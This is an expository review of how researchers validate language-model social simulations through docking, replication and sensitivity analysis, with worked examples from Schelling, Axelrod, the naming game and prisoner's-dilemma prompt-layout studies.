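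A researcher can test how well a model applies a rule without simulating a society. A resident of Schelling's board has up to eight neighbors, each like or unlike the resident, which gives 45 possible combinations. The researcher can present each combination to the model a hundred times and compare the replies with the rule. This test will show if the replies are right for three neighbors but wrong for five, which a whole-city average may hide.

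When agents are free to decide, it makes more sense to match the environments of the two models and let the decisions differ. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares language-model agents in a sustainability game with coded agents in the same environment. The researchers drew the coded agents' preferences for producing and attacking at random and did not try to imitate the language models. They can then interpret the language-model agents' behavior by comparing it with the outcomes of many known rules. Zhang and colleagues use a similar design in a simulation of segregation in Chicago, where five coded models use the same map and limits on moving as the language-model households.

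Zhang and colleagues also gave agents in Schelling's model more to consider. When agents saw only the neighborhood statistics that the coded rule uses, everyone was satisfied by step 12, as in the coded version. When the prompt described the neighborhood in words and gave agents a cost of moving and a degree of patience, the board reached the same segregated end state, but not until step 18. That delay matters if a study asks how quickly a policy takes effect, but not if it looks only at the final pattern.

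### Is agreement with an idealized model circular?

Schelling's model is a poor account of American cities, so using docking with it as a test of realism could favor the worse simulation. Real residents consider rent and schools, and a language model that captured this would agree less well with Schelling's model than one that mechanically applied a threshold.

Axtell and colleagues expected docking to supplement comparison with the real world, not replace it. Docking can show that a program works in a case where the researcher knows the answer, and it can reveal the conditions under which two models diverge. In the Schelling run with patient agents, for example, the researchers could attribute the delay to the new information because the plain version had matched the coded model.

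This reply is convincing as long as researchers don't claim more than that. Zhang and colleagues present their ten classic models as a check before applying the method to policy, and they test the policy simulations separately against records such as the census. A simulation supported only by its agreement with Schelling's model would lack that evidence from records.

Agreement also covers only the results that both models produce. *Model alignment of anthrax attack simulations* (2004) compared BioWar, a detailed agent-based model, with a simpler model of how anthrax progresses through a population. The population totals were close, but BioWar also produced results that the simpler model could not, so the comparison did not test them. Likewise, comparing a language-model simulation with a coded version that has no conversations does not test the conversations.

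Docking may also show that the language model isn't needed. In the comparison by Blando and colleagues, the coded version gave the same result in a tiny fraction of the time. If a study needs only that result, the coded version is the better choice.

### Docking to a model that everyone knows

Leakage makes agreement with a famous model less convincing, because the training data describes both the model's rules and its result. An agent that recognizes Schelling's setup might move toward its own kind largely regardless of who its neighbors are.

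Using a language model to write the rules avoids putting an opaque agent in the simulation, but the language model may still reproduce a familiar model. In *Beyond Black-Box Agents* (Tang and Törnberg, 2026), a language model proposes explicit rules that researchers can inspect before ordinary code runs them. Given a description of Schelling's problem, it produced a rule that led to clusters similar to Schelling's. Tang and Törnberg acknowledge that it may have been reproducing his model.

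The rule it wrote also differs from Schelling's. An agent moves if a weighted average of the share of similar neighbors and the share of nearby squares that are vacant is below a threshold. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, an agent with 60% similar neighbors and 25% vacant squares has an average of 0.425 and moves, although it would stay under Schelling's rule with a threshold of one-half. Different rules again produced similar maps. Because both rules are explicit, anyone can find the cases where they give different results, which would be much harder if the language model made each decision.

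Docking to a coded model with an unfamiliar rule helps show whether language-model agents are applying the rule or recalling a known result. A researcher could tell agents to move when more than half their neighbors are like them. If the language-model agents still segregate while those in the coded version mix, they aren't following the instruction. This test doesn't need human results for comparison, which a completely new game lacks, because the coded version can produce the correct result for any rule in seconds. It only works for agents that have been given a rule, since a coded version can't show what freely deciding agents ought to do.

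### Mixed populations

In a hybrid design, some agents use a language model and others follow coded rules. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues used this design, and Blando and colleagues tested it with the smallest possible share of language-model agents. A researcher could raise the share in steps, from one agent to a tenth of the population to all of it, and see when the results begin to differ from those of the fully coded version. A sudden change at some share would suggest that language-model agents are influencing one another in a way that tests of single agents miss.

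Hybrids can also make large simulations practical. Zhang and colleagues describe simulations of 1,000 Twitter users during public debates about sexual harassment, abortion and racial justice. Language models played 300 influential and active users, and the other 700 followed one of five coded rules for changing opinions. Each language-model user had a coded double, whose attitude the program updated at every step to match the user's latest message. The 700 rule-based users responded to these doubles.

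The researchers compared each hybrid with a fully coded model that used the same rule and settings. Over 14 steps of 12 hours each, the hybrid correlated more closely with the real users' average attitude in all 15 comparisons. In the sexual harassment debate, the best hybrid reached 0.724 and the best coded model 0.483. In the abortion debate, the scores were much closer, at 0.758 and 0.733, and a hybrid with a different coded rule reached only 0.427, so the rule for ordinary users still mattered a great deal.

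Some of the improvement may come from better information instead of better decisions. The language-model users could read news that the researchers introduced during the run, whereas the coded rules only update a numerical attitude. A coded model whose attitudes shift when news arrives would be a fairer comparison. Influence also ran only from opinion leaders to ordinary users, so the simulation can't show ordinary users changing leaders' minds.

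### Docking across frameworks

Researchers can also build the same language-model simulation in two software frameworks. Abrahamsson and colleagues did something similar with two programs for the shared-memory experiment. The programs disagreed, which led the researchers to find a parser that rejected usable replies.

This kind of docking is easier if researchers can replace one part of a simulation at a time. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) proposes dividing a simulation's configuration into environments, agents, a simulation engine and evaluation metrics. A researcher could then keep the prompts and environment and change only the engine that sets the order of turns, which might expose a scheduling difference like the one in Sugarscape. Recording the metrics matters too, because two frameworks may count the same clusters differently.

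The shared description also has to specify how the agents work. Downes and colleagues point to a platform that generates simulations from standard written descriptions of agent-based models. Those descriptions cover the types of agents and how they interact, but not how the program assembles a prompt or turns a reply into an action, so two frameworks could follow the same description and still contain different agents. If both frameworks also call the same language model, comparing them can't show that the model makes agents too polite or too similar, which is a reason to change the language model in a separate test.

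## Can the result be rebuilt from the published description?

Replication rebuilds a single published model from its description, whereas docking compares models that different people designed. Running the original code again is a different test from replication, although people often use the same word for both.

### Running old code and writing new code

Suppose a modeler wants agents to move when fewer than half of their neighbors are like them, but types "half or fewer" by mistake. Anyone who reruns the program will get the published numbers. This can show that the numbers came from the program and that it still works, but it won't reveal the mistake. A researcher who writes a new program from the description would probably code the rule as intended, get a different result and look for the reason.

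Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, define replication as writing a new working program for a model that researchers have already described and programmed. The new version can differ from the old one in time of writing, hardware, programming language, software toolkit, algorithms and the people involved. They rank these differences by how likely each is to change the results, with time the least likely.

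How researchers can repeat an old simulation depends on which parts of it survive. In the 1980s, Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which computer strategies played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. According to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), only a report of the first tournament remains, so anyone who wants to repeat it has to rebuild it. The strategies submitted to the second survive as Fortran code, but the final tournament code does not, so reviving that tournament means running the old strategies in a newly written one.

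### Ties in the tag model

A well-known replication concerns the model that Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) presented in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*. They asked whether agents that remember nothing and rarely meet twice could still come to help one another. Each of 100 agents has a tolerance and a tag, a number between 0 and 1 that others can see. An agent donates to another if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. The giver then loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1 point.

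In each generation, every agent gets a fixed number of chances to donate, called pairings. The program then compares each agent with another chosen at random, and the one with the higher score leaves an offspring. The offspring inherits its parent's tag and tolerance, apart from occasional mutations. Agents donated in 73.6% of encounters when given three pairings, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, but in only 4.3% when given two.

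In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) built two new versions of the published model independently. The new versions agreed with each other, and they matched the published results for three or more pairings. But with two pairings, agents in the new versions donated in 42.6% of encounters, about ten times the published rate.

The cause was how the program handled ties. Riolo and colleagues wrote that the agent with the higher score produces the offspring, but they didn't specify what happens when scores are equal. Edmonds and Hales tried three rules for ties. With two pairings, the donation rate was 42.6% when a coin toss decided the winner, 49.6% when the randomly chosen opponent won, and 4.4% when the current agent won, which is almost exactly the published figure.

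Ties probably matter because most agents score zero when donations are rare. If the current agent wins every tie, the program rarely copies another agent. If a coin toss decides ties, the program copies some agents by luck, and the copies share a tag. A group with identical tags can therefore form by chance, and its members then donate to one another. This explanation fits another experiment by Edmonds and Hales, who fixed every tolerance at zero so that agents donated only to those with exactly the same tag. With three pairings, the donation rate was 75.3% when a coin toss decided ties and zero when the current agent won them.

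The missing rule was arguably in the original paper. Riolo and colleagues mention that one can also think of reproduction as learning, in which an agent adopts another's tag and tolerance if the other's score is higher. On that reading, an agent whose score ties with the other's keeps its own traits, which is the rule that gives the published figures. But this remark is in a parenthesis about interpretation, where a programmer might not look for a rule.

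Once their model matched the original, Edmonds and Hales could test what the original results showed. They changed the donation rule so that the difference in tags had to be less than the tolerance, where the original had also allowed the two to be equal, and donation stopped completely. Because tolerance cannot fall below zero, the original rule had forced every agent to donate to agents with an identical tag. When Edmonds and Hales added slight noise to the tags of offspring, so that copies no longer matched exactly, the donation rate with three pairings fell from 73.7% to 4.0%.

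Riolo and colleagues concluded that helping those who are sufficiently similar can establish cooperation. Edmonds and Hales replaced this with a narrower claim, that cooperation can arise when agents must help their exact copies, and groups of these copies can reproduce themselves exactly. They also concluded that nobody can trust a simulation result that others have not replicated. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one case, but the case does show how a problem can stay hidden. At three pairings, the setting that Riolo and colleagues used for their main example, the new versions came within half a percentage point of the published rate, so a replication that checked only that setting would have found nothing wrong.

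### The order of events in the ethnocentrism model

Axelrod and Hammond built a model to study how favoring one's own group might spread. Agents of four colors live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each inherits one rule for whether to help neighbors of its own color and another for neighbors of a different color. An ethnocentric agent helps only its own color. At each time step, agents begin with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbor lowers that chance by one percentage point, and receiving help raises it by three. Agents can reproduce only into an adjacent empty square. Each agent also has a 10% chance of dying at each time step. Near the end of the runs, about 76% of agents were ethnocentric.

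Wilensky programmed his own version of the model while listening to Axelrod describe it at a conference in 2003. When one of Axelrod's graduate students later compared the two versions, only 69% of the agents in Wilensky's were ethnocentric, and the cooperation rate was 80%, compared with 74% in Axelrod's.

Rand then looked for the cause. In Wilensky's program, two neighbors decided simultaneously whether to help each other, whereas in the original they acted in turn. Wilensky and Rand proved that this did not affect the outcome. They also found that the student had misread the variable "cc-count" as the number of cooperative acts, when it counted the agents that helped everyone. Correcting this made the two models look, if anything, less alike.

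Two other details did matter. In the original, agents interacted before they reproduced. In Wilensky's version, reproduction and death came first, so new arrivals had to reproduce before any neighbor could help them. This made the population smaller and the results more variable. The original program also shuffled the agents before each round of reproduction, while Wilensky's kept the same arbitrary order throughout a run, so the same agents always had first choice of the empty squares.

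After Wilensky and Rand changed both details, 74.7% of their agents were ethnocentric, compared with 76.3% in the original. The share of actions consistent with ethnocentrism was also very close. Cooperation was still significantly higher than in the original, at 76.8% against 74.2%. They had agreed beforehand to match all three measures, but decided to disregard this one because the original claims concerned ethnocentrism. That is reasonable, but the replication was less successful than planned. The match on the other measures is also less certain than it looks, because each version was run only ten times. The published averages and standard deviations give a 90% confidence interval of about −1.2 to 4.3 percentage points for the remaining gap in ethnocentric agents.

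Axelrod and Hammond's written description lists the stages in the right order and has agents reproduce in random order. But Wilensky had worked from a talk, and neither detail seemed important until the results differed. Wilensky and Rand advise replicators to make a first attempt before reading the original code or contacting its authors. Otherwise they may fail to test the published description because they copy assumptions it leaves out.

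The main finding survived in this case, but Axelrod's results on how social norms evolve were less robust. In *Appearances can be deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) could get the opposite results by running his model for longer, changing some parameters slightly or altering arbitrary assumptions.

### The ODD protocol

In 2006, ecologists introduced a standard format for describing agent-based models, called ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details"), partly to make replication easier. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) gives the current version, which has seven elements.

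An ODD description begins with the model's purpose and the real-world patterns used to judge it. It then lists the entities and their variables, which in Schelling's model would be the counters, their types and their positions. The next two elements are the schedule, which sets out what happens and in what order, and the design concepts, such as which behavior the modeler imposes and which emerges from agents' decisions. The last three are the starting conditions, any outside data, and the submodels, which describe each process in enough detail to program it.

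In an ODD description, Axelrod and Hammond would have stated in the schedule that interaction precedes reproduction. The rule for ties would belong in the reproduction submodel, but the format can't make an author notice that ties occur. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that many ODD descriptions are still too incomplete to rebuild a model from, because modelers tend to describe the model in their heads. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". They also recommend pointing readers to the relevant code.

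ODD works best when an agent's behavior is a rule that the author can write as text, an equation or a short algorithm. For a language-model version of Schelling's model, an author might write that each resident considers its neighbors and recent experiences and then decides whether to move. That sentence fits the format, but a programmer would still need the exact prompt, the language model and its settings, how many experiences to include, and how to read the reply. Authors can put the prompt under "submodels", but ODD doesn't require them to. It also has no obvious place for details that affect every process, such as the version of the language model.

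### Five blocks for language-model agents

Downes and colleagues designed ODD+LLM to fill this gap. It keeps the seven elements and adds five blocks.

| Block | What the author records |
|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | What agents remember and retrieve, what actions and tools they have, and how they communicate |
| Identity | Where personas come from, their exact wording, how they differ and whether they change |
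| Inference configuration | The exact version, provider and settings of every model the simulation uses |
| Behavioral submodel | For each kind of request to a model, the information it contains, its wording and order, and how the program turns the reply into an action |
| Validation | The number of runs, how much they vary, and comparisons with people or simpler models |

The behavioral submodel is the most detailed block, with 15 items for each kind of request. Five of these concern what happens after the model replies: how the program extracts an answer, which answers are invalid, how often it tries again, what it does if every attempt fails, and how often that happens.

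### Rebuilding the naming game

To test whether such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt the version of the naming game in which 24 agents try to agree on either M or Q. They chose six details that a programmer would have to settle. The original study specified four in its supplementary material and one in its main text, but didn't specify how to handle unreadable replies. The team built a baseline and seven variants, each with one change from the baseline, and ran each version 20 times.

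| Version | Share of runs settling on M | 95% confidence interval | Average rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.57 | 16.1 |
| History written as prose, not a table | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.66 | 15.6 |
| History written as JSON | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.52 | 17.6 |
| Oldest interaction listed first | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.66 | 19.9 |
| Score covers the whole game, not the last five interactions | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.57 | 14.9 |
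| Every agent paired once per round | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.74 | 19.4 |
| Random choice after an unreadable reply, with no retry | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.57 | 15.3 |
| Model addressed as a player | 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 | 5.3 |

The last variant reverses an unusual instruction. Ashery and colleagues prompted the language model to act as an outside observer and predict a player's next choice, and the program then used the prediction as that player's move. They explain this in the main text, but a reader who thinks of the agents as players could easily overlook it. When Downes and colleagues told the model that it was playing, all 20 runs settled on M, compared with 7 of 20 under the observer prompt, and they did so about three times as fast. If the instruction made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in 50,000 comparisons.

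Individual agents also preferred the name M, but the strength of their preference did not predict how often their groups settled on it. Without any history, baseline agents chose M 68% of the time, but their groups settled on it in only 7 of 20 runs. Agents addressed as players chose M 59% of the time at first, and their groups always settled on it. Downes and colleagues think the baseline result of 7 in 20 may be due to chance, since it is compatible with an even split.

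All eight versions reproduced the finding that agents come to share a name. The baseline did not reproduce the other main finding, that groups favor one name even though their members start without a preference. Its individual agents had a preference from the start, but its groups showed no detectable preference. The version that ignored the original instruction came closer to the published pattern of groups converging on a favored name.

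This is weak evidence against the original finding, because Downes and colleagues also changed the language model and its settings. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the four original models. They set the temperature to 0.7 instead of 0.5 and allowed replies of up to 1,024 tokens (fragments of text) instead of six. Six tokens are too few for the step-by-step reasoning that the original prompt asked for. Any of these changes could have affected the result. Downes and colleagues point out that the original settings were in the supplementary material but easy to miss, so their own rebuilding is an example of the problem they were studying.

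### How many runs would be enough?

The six variants that kept the observer instruction ended between 0.30 and 0.55. Downes and colleagues could not distinguish any of them from the baseline, but 20 runs are too few to conclude that the changes had no effect. The largest gap was between the baseline, at 0.35, and the variant that paired every agent once per round, at 0.55.

Suppose those were the true probabilities of settling on M. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% significance level, needs approximately this many runs of each version:

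n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.35 × 0.65 + 0.55 × 0.45] / (0.55 − 0.35)² ≈ 94

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the desired 80% chance of detecting the difference. The terms in square brackets measure how much the outcome varies between runs, and the denominator is the squared difference between the two probabilities. With only 20 runs of each version, the chance of detecting the difference is about one in four.

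Running all eight versions 94 times would take 752 runs instead of 160. At about 200 model requests per run, that is roughly 150,000 requests. Comparing seven variants with the same baseline also makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction for this raises the requirement to about 150 runs per version. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 0.40 versus 0.50, would take about 385 runs per version even without the correction.

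### What 28 papers left out

Downes and colleagues also examined 28 published simulations. For each detail, they asked whether an independent programmer could determine it from the paper and any linked material without guessing. They scored it 2 if it was fully determined, 1 if partly and 0 if not at all.

Of the 306 details scored for building prompts and handling replies, 236 (77%) scored below 2, with 133 (43%) undetermined and 103 (34%) partly determined. Gaps were more common in handling replies, where 96% of details were not fully determined, than in building prompts, where the figure was 62%. No paper fully specified its main request to the model.

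One person assigned all the scores using new criteria, and nobody checked whether a second reader would agree. The line between "partly" and "fully" determined is a matter of judgment, so the 77% is only a rough estimate. The papers left an average of 25 choices open, but judging by the naming game, these vary greatly in importance.

Downes and colleagues have not yet tested whether ODD+LLM helps anyone rebuild a simulation. A standard place for each detail would plausibly help, because the observer instruction and the tie rule were both in the original papers but easy to overlook. A direct test would be to give one group of programmers an ordinary paper and another group the same paper with the five blocks completed, then compare the programs they write.

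### Five experiments that the PIMMUR team ran again

*The PIMMUR Principles*, the audit of 576 studies, also reran five published experiments, first with the original prompts and data, then with the design changed to follow its principles. These experiments were chosen because they had complete public code, claimed to resemble human behavior, and either steered the agents or made the hypothesis easy to recognize. The results therefore can't show what share of all published simulations would hold up.

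The fake news result weakened when the team deleted the instruction to show confirmation bias. The gap between the two designs was 23 percentage points with the original wording and 16 points with rephrased prompts. Each condition had 18 runs but only six news stories, so the runs are not fully independent. The shorter prompt didn't necessarily produce a realistic crowd, because agents used knowledge from their training to reject false scientific stories. In nearly all of those runs, everyone disbelieved the story within five rounds.

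In the social-balance experiment, the team hid the theory, varied the agents' profiles, and also let agents describe their feelings in their own words. With all these changes, 34% of groups ended up balanced, compared with 61% originally. The team writes that balance "vanishes", which seems too strong. A group counts as balanced if all three agents are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. If those feelings have to be mutual, only 5 of the 64 starting arrangements (8%) are balanced, so the agents still moved toward balance.

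The third experiment was a telephone game, in which a message passes along a chain of 15 agents. The original prompt told them to repeat it "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message lost its meaning significantly faster, which undermines the original finding that agents pass on information faithfully. The team found no significant difference between chains without the instruction and chains whose agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible, but that doesn't prove the two were equivalent. Whether the instruction was a flaw is also debatable. People who play the game usually try to repeat what they heard, so a request for accuracy may be part of the situation the simulation represents.

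The fourth experiment tested whether agents follow the majority. The original prompt told an agent how many others had chosen each answer to a multiple-choice question. In the new version, the agent had to work out the majority view from a discussion with other agents, whom the team had told to favor a particular answer. Across 2,152 questions, agents were less likely to switch answers in the new version, and in some configurations the effect disappeared. The odds of switching differed by a factor of 1.54 between the two designs, which is about the difference between 40% and 30% of agents switching. The new version also tests something different, because a discussion gives agents arguments they can evaluate and resist if they are bad, while a count does not.

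The growing friendship network was the only result that was clearly reproduced. Each newcomer talked to every existing member and chose friends based on its impressions, instead of seeing how many friends everyone had. The resulting distribution of friendships was statistically indistinguishable from the original. To limit the number of conversations, the team used 300 agents instead of 2,500, which required 44,850 conversations per run rather than more than three million. With so few agents, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference between the distributions.

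### Is a changed design still a replication?

Wilensky and Rand define a replication as a new program for the same model. Deleting an instruction or replacing a list of facts with a conversation produces a different model. It would be misleading to say that the four weakened results "failed to replicate", because the PIMMUR team saw the original patterns when it used the original designs. The team's changes show that those patterns depend on features that the original studies had not treated as the cause.

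Edmonds and Hales first matched the published results of the tag model, then added noise to the tags to find out whether similarity or exact copying had produced them. The change was small, and its effect was easy to interpret. The fake news and telephone experiments come close to this, because their main change was a single instruction. In the social-balance and herd experiments, the team changed both what agents knew and how they interacted, so the new results can't be attributed to one cause.

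### What a retired model takes away

Providers can change or withdraw hosted language models, so Wilensky and Rand's view that time is the difference least likely to affect a replication doesn't hold for simulations that use them. A researcher who has to rebuild a simulation with a substitute model can't easily tell whether a different result comes from the new model or from a gap in the published description. Downes and colleagues, for example, can't tell why their baseline didn't show the original groups' preference for one name.

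Using a pinned version reduces the risk. Providers often offer a general model name, which may point to a newer model from one month to the next, and a dated version, which is meant to stay the same. Under ODD+LLM, authors should report the dated version and details such as the numerical precision at which the model runs. They may not be able to supply all of this. Downes and colleagues recorded the version and the dates, but their provider did not reveal the system fingerprint or let them set the precision.

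A pinned version also lasts only as long as the provider offers it. The PIMMUR team used dated OpenAI models for the fake news, telephone and herd experiments, so nobody will be able to repeat those exactly once OpenAI withdraws the models. The team used Llama 3 70B, which has downloadable weights, for the social-balance experiment. A researcher who keeps a copy of the weights can run that experiment for as long as suitable hardware and software exist.

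Open weights let researchers rerun a model instead of relying on a report of its behavior, just as the surviving Fortran code lets them rerun strategies from Axelrod's second tournament. Researchers also need to archive the prompts, settings, numerical precision and the software that runs the model.

Researchers could still replicate the naming game more directly, since three of its four original models were open-weight Llama models. They could first rebuild the game with Llama 3.1 and the original settings. If groups no longer favored M, the description or the original result would be in doubt. If groups still favored M, the researchers could switch to a newer model and change nothing else. A different result would then show that the preference depends on the language model.

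## Does the result survive changes that should not matter?

In a sensitivity analysis of a rule-based model, researchers mostly vary numbers. In a language-model simulation, the inputs also include the wording and layout of the prompt, and changing these can change the result even when the information stays the same. Because of this effect, called representation sensitivity, researchers have to test changes that a human reader would consider trivial.

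### Varying numbers

The simplest method changes one input at a time. With Schelling's model, a researcher could fix the share of empty squares and raise the threshold in small steps, running the model many times at each step. In *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?* (2016), ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg tried three methods on a model of agents that harvest a renewable resource. None gave a complete picture, but the researchers recommend starting with an extended version of the one-at-a-time method because it helps reveal a model's mechanisms and the patterns they produce.

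Changing one input at a time misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. A factorial design finds them by running every combination. Suppose a researcher tests two language models with two layouts of the same persona and gets these cooperation rates:

| | Persona as paragraph | Persona as list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 22% | 60% |
| Model B | 96% | 96% | 96% |
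| Average | 97% | 59% | 78% |

The researcher can then divide the variance of the four results (1,046) among the inputs. The averages for the two layouts are each 19 points from the overall average, so layout accounts for 19² = 361. The averages for the two models are each 18 points from it, so the choice of model accounts for 18² = 324. The remaining 361 comes from the interaction between layout and model. Each source contributes about a third, but a researcher who had tested only model B would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

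When a simulation has many settings, researchers can test a random sample of the combinations. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues ran a simulated social network 595 times, sampling from 1,024 possible combinations of settings. Adding a biased news account in the best-connected position had no measurable effect. Some effects depended on the language model or the number of agents, so the researchers could not reliably predict a combination's result from the separate effects of its settings.

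How thorough a sensitivity analysis needs to be depends on the model's purpose. *One size does not fit all*, a guide to choosing a method, says simple methods may be enough for abstract, exploratory models. But many modelers skip even those. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, cite a survey of papers from 2009 and 2010, more than three-quarters of which had no serious sensitivity analysis.

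### Varying text

Most of these methods assume that inputs are numbers, such as a threshold that a researcher can sample across the whole range from 0 to 1. The wording and format of a prompt can't be sampled this way, because there is no midpoint between a paragraph and a table, and no complete list of ways to describe a retired teacher.

Rule-based modelers have a milder version of this problem, because agents' rules aren't numbers either. Borgonovo and colleagues treat alternative rules as options in a factorial design. They tried this on a classic model of organizations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move around and meet by chance, and found that a non-numerical element had the most influence on the results.

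Researchers can treat prompts the same way, by writing several versions and comparing the results. But those results are little evidence about other wordings. Sampling wordings at random from a large set, as Manning and Horton did with games, would at least let them generalize to that set.

Researchers also have to decide whether two versions of a prompt mean the same thing. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (Williams and Hosseinichimeh, 2026) tested small changes in wording in a simulated epidemic with 100 agents. Each day, ChatGPT received each agent's traits, its health and the local infection rate, and decided whether the agent would stay home. Changing the agents' names or replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" it had no detectable effect on how many agents went out at a given infection rate. However, replacing "knows" with "learns" kept more of them at home.

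The researchers had predicted this, since people who have only just heard of a virus may be more cautious. If so, the agents were responding to a different situation, not just to different wording. Each version had only five runs, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects of the synonyms and names.

It is still unclear why prompts with the same meaning can produce different replies. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that the template around a question affects a model's scores for possible next words more than the question does.

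### One persona in three layouts

The most striking evidence of representation sensitivity in a simulation comes from Ye, Cao and colleagues' position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), and their fuller study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026). Two copies of a language model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing.

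Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times with each of four models. This table shows how cooperation changed in the October study, in percentage points:

| Model | List instead of paragraph | Table instead of paragraph |
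|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The May paper reported almost the same gaps, at 76, 77, 36 and 1 points.

The three versions differ slightly in content. The paragraph mentions "staying competitive" in passing, while the list makes it a separate command, "Stay strategic and competitive". But the table contains the same command, and GPT-5.2 agents cooperated nearly as often with the table as with the paragraph, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. The program also counts an unreadable reply as a defection if a second attempt fails. Readers would need to know how often this happened with each layout to rule it out as a cause.

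Ye and colleagues also described the game in three ways. The largest difference between descriptions was 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 and between 3.3 and 9.0 points for the other models. One description calls cooperation "safer" and defection "riskier". This is backwards, because a cooperator can end up with nothing and a defector always gets at least 1 point. That description therefore changes what the agents are told about the game as well as the tone.

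The format of the agents' memory mattered less. Switching between a table and a narrative, with or without summary statistics, changed cooperation by at most 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude and 1.0 for DeepSeek. Gemini's largest difference, 13.8 points, was not statistically significant, so a sizable effect remains possible.

### How interaction changes the effect

The effect of the layout also depended on the opponent. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against four simple coded strategies, and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Playing against a copy of the same model also increased the effect for Claude (from 32 to 78 points) and Gemini (from 7 to 36), but reduced it for DeepSeek (from 10 to 1).

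Retaliation could make a small difference grow. Suppose an agent defects at random in 1% of rounds with one layout and 20% with another, and never cooperates again once its opponent has defected. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it would cooperate 99% of the time with the first layout and 80% with the second, a 19-point difference. If two such agents played each other for ten rounds, they would cooperate about 91% of the time with the first layout and 25% with the second, a 66-point difference.

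Testing agents separately takes less compute, but it can overstate or understate how much a change affects the simulation. Switching from the paragraph to the table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 59 points against the coded strategies, but by only about 1 point when two agents played each other.

### The echo-chamber simulation

The team's other simulation placed 100 agents, each with a fixed opinion on AI regulation, on a fixed social network. In each of 15 rounds, about 30 agents became active, saw recent posts from their neighbors, and could post, repost, reply or stay silent.

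The researchers measured how many reposts and replies stayed within an opinion group. They also calculated an assortativity score, (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share), which is 0 if agents mix at random and 1 if they interact only within their group. If 54% of interactions stay within a group and 39% would by chance, the score is about 0.25.

In the May paper, network structure and feed size affected GPT-5.2's results. When agents started with more like-minded neighbors, the score rose from 0.142 to 0.287. Giving the best-connected positions to supporters of regulation instead of opponents raised the within-group share from 69% to 76%. Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the score from 0.247 to 0.277. Giving them a longer memory or making them active more often had no significant effect.

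The October study contradicted part of this. With GPT-5.2, the larger feed changed the score by only 0.001, compared with 0.030 in the May paper, but more frequent activity raised it by 0.068. More frequent activity raised the score in all four models, and a longer memory raised it in three. The October study used a better statistical test, but that doesn't explain why the estimated effect of feed size shrank. The earlier result may have been due to chance, especially as the May paper did not correct for testing several settings.

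In October, the team also rewrote each agent's persona from a list into prose and replaced numerical opinions such as −2 with words such as "strongly oppose". GPT-5.2 agents almost always chose the same type of action as before, but they addressed people from other groups more often, and the score fell by 0.194. The difference between the least and most like-minded networks in the May paper was smaller, at 0.145, so how the persona is written may matter more than the social structure the simulation is meant to study. DeepSeek agents addressed people from other groups less often after the rewrite.

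### Deciding which changes should matter

Ye and colleagues propose organizing such tests with TRAILS, a taxonomy of 13 kinds of change. Eight alter the simulated system, and five alter only how the language model receives information about it.

| Kind of change | What researchers can vary |
|---|---|
| Design of individual agents | The language model, agents' attributes and goals, their beliefs and reasoning, their memory |
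| Design of interactions | Who acts when and how, interventions such as moderation |
| Design of the whole system | The network and platform rules, the size and makeup of the population |
| Representation | Layout, order and placement of instructions, wording, form of the interaction history, order of otherwise identical interactions |

Researchers then fill in an audit card for a specific claim. They state the claim, choose the changes to test, and explain whether each change has a meaningful counterpart in the social situation. Before running the tests, they decide what would count as the claim surviving. Afterward, they report the size and uncertainty of each effect and give a verdict. The claim is "robust" if it survives every change tested, "scope-limited" if it holds only under some social conditions, "implementation-sensitive" if it depends on choices that should not matter, and "inconclusive"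 if the evidence is insufficient.

If an echo chamber appears only when agents start with like-minded neighbors, the researcher has learned where the claim applies, but if it depends on personas being written as lists, the claim depends on the software. A change in presentation can also be socially relevant. Ye and colleagues treat the description of the prisoner's dilemma this way, so a claim about cooperation should state which description the agents received.

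Some of these judgments are debatable. Ye and colleagues classify feed size as irrelevant to their echo-chamber claim, but it would be central to a study of platform design.

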